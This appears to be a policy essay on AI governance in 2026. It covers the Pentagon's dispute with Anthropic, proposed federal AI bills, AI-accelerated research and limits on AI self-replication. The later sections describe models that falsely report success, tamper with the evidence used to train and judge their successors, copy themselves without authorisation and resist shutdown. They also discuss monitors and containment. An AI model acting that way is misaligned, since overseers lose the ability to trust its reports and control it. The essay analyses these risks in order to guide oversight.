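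### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

A large buyer can ask a developer directly for fewer restrictions. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the Department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

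The Department's position has a reasonable basis. Elected officials and courts, unlike a private supplier, answer to the public for what the military does. An army also can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to a lawful operation. But if the law is the only limit, it may leave new uses of AI largely unrestricted. Anthropic's terms would have restricted some uses that the law permits.

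Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

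Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two separate laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allows the Department to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C.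 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute began over contract terms, which can forbid a use that the model would carry out, but the appeals court's reasoning also applies to trained dispositions. The majority held that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By this logic, a developer's power to train new refusals into a model is a risk to the buyer. A buyer who thinks so will prefer suppliers who give up that power. This reversed selection works against the developer's control as well as against particular refusals.

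Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can resist such pressure. The contract was worth about 0.15% of the money the company now has on hand, so it could afford to lose it. The designation could cost far more, because contractors who can't use Claude for defence work may find it simpler to use another model for everything. A smaller developer that depended on military sales would find it much harder to refuse. Any supplier that accepts the Department's terms can take the work.

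### What governments could require

The government that penalised Anthropic for its limits has also asked AI companies to take more care. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

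The accord is voluntary, but the auditors could make other commitments more effective. If they credibly confirmed that each company had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have the evidence it needs to act on its promise to match careful rivals. But the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have no common standard to check against. If companies can choose their own auditors, they may also prefer lenient ones.

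Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This makes it harder for a company to loosen a commitment quietly, but does not by itself stop it from doing so openly.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three stronger proposals that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes further legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but opposes a general pause.

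| Measure | Main requirements | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Safety teams, outside auditors and minimum internal controls | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Would bind if passed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Would bind if passed |
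| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to others from a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft; would bind if passed |
| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, power to block risky training, and the wait between models | An essay; would bind only if Congress made it law |

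A law would remove the difficulty Anthropic cited for weakening its pledge, at least among the companies the law covered, because none of them could gain customers by skipping a required safeguard. But the law might come late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, and a company that released four versions a year would release six in that time. Amodei made a similar complaint in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

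According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can pay for evaluators and paperwork more easily than a start-up can. An equal wait for everyone might also preserve the leaders' advantage. If one company is 90 days ahead of another and both have to wait 75 days after finishing a model, the first is still 90 days ahead.

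The plan could still make AI safer, since a rule can protect both the public and its supporters' profits. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by exempting small developers and giving the decisions to people the companies do not choose. Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. Sacks's objection is more relevant to who writes and enforces the rules than to whether there should be any. The objection will matter more if governments come to need their citizens less, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because companies lobbying for lenient rules would then face less opposition from voters.

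### When AI helps choose its successor

So far, people and institutions have done the selecting, but developers increasingly use AI to build and test new AI. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, which is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly in large part because AI automates research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power that would normally grow ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold. The threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown with other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

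METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used internal company data to examine this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not meet the company's threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this second statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction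 of the company's research.

METR's assessment shows why outside evaluators are useful and how a company can limit them. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could not have discovered from the report alone. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

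If AI systems write the tests, run them and summarise the results, they influence which version a company releases, even if a person makes the final decision. Anthropic warns that models used widely inside an AI company could manipulate how the company trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe. It recommends that developers consider whether AI has tampered with much of their key evidence.

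A biased AI reviewer can do damage without planning to deceive. Suppose that human reviewers catch 80% of the model versions that falsely report success, and an AI reviewer catches 90%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of these versions pass both reviews. But if the AI reviewer comes from the same lineage and regards the same false reports as honest, it catches none, and 20% pass. Each dishonest version that passes may help review the next one, so the fault can maintain itself, much as Finnveden and colleagues hoped good values would.

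Developers could use a reviewer from a different lineage, or have people recheck a random sample of its decisions. They could also keep an old, well-tested model as the judge, although it might miss subtle faults in a far more capable model. All of these take time. If research doubles in speed and the number of human reviewers stays the same, the reviewers have half as long to examine each improvement. Amodei's proposed wait would give them some of that time back.

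Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to delay only in the two situations that involve competitors. The company plans to invest in stronger security, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' dispositions and publish reports that outsiders review. It intends to use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, so it would still depend partly on AI judges.

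### Thresholds for AI reproduction

Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh note that Müller and colleagues would treat fine-tuned versions, merged models and adapters (small additions to a model's weights) as genetic material, so this control would extend beyond whole models.

Models whose weights are already public would be hard to control centrally. A regulator could more realistically focus on agents that can obtain computing power and start copies of themselves, since stored weights do not reproduce until someone runs them.

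Leading developers now give self-copying less weight in their frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that leads to further evaluation rather than automatically to stricter safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved the ability to replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources from its main list of risks to one for further research, because it had not yet worked out well enough how such harm would occur. Both decisions were defensible when models could do little of this. Models have since copied themselves without authorisation in experiments, as Müller and colleagues point out, which strengthens the case for a firm threshold.

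Rana and Singh argue that existing rules cover what a model can do and how people intend to use it, but would not reveal when an agent had begun to evolve. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine whether a system can become a lineage. It would check for their five properties, including the ability to create new instances and selection, which could come from test scores, user engagement, sales or success at avoiding detection. To show why this is urgent, they cite Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run.

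They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering instructions, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, the models that score answers in training, and deployment settings. If a customer-service agent became dishonest, investigators could use these records to find the version where the change began and the other agents that inherited it.

Before releasing an agent, developers would have to show that it could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. The agent would also have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant would run in an isolated environment while an independent system logged its riskiest actions. It would also carry a digital signature that its maker could revoke, but signatures would stop a rogue copy only if the companies that rent out computers refused to run unsigned agents.

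Most of these requirements are prohibitions that an agent either meets or fails, and Rana and Singh do not propose numerical limits. One possible limit, based on epidemiology, would cap the average number of working copies that each unauthorised copy produces before someone stops it. At an average of 0.9, a hundred escaped copies would produce about 900 more and then die out, whereas at 1.1 the hundred would grow to about 260 after ten generations and keep growing. Variants that copied themselves better would raise the average over time, so a regulator would have to set the limit well below one.
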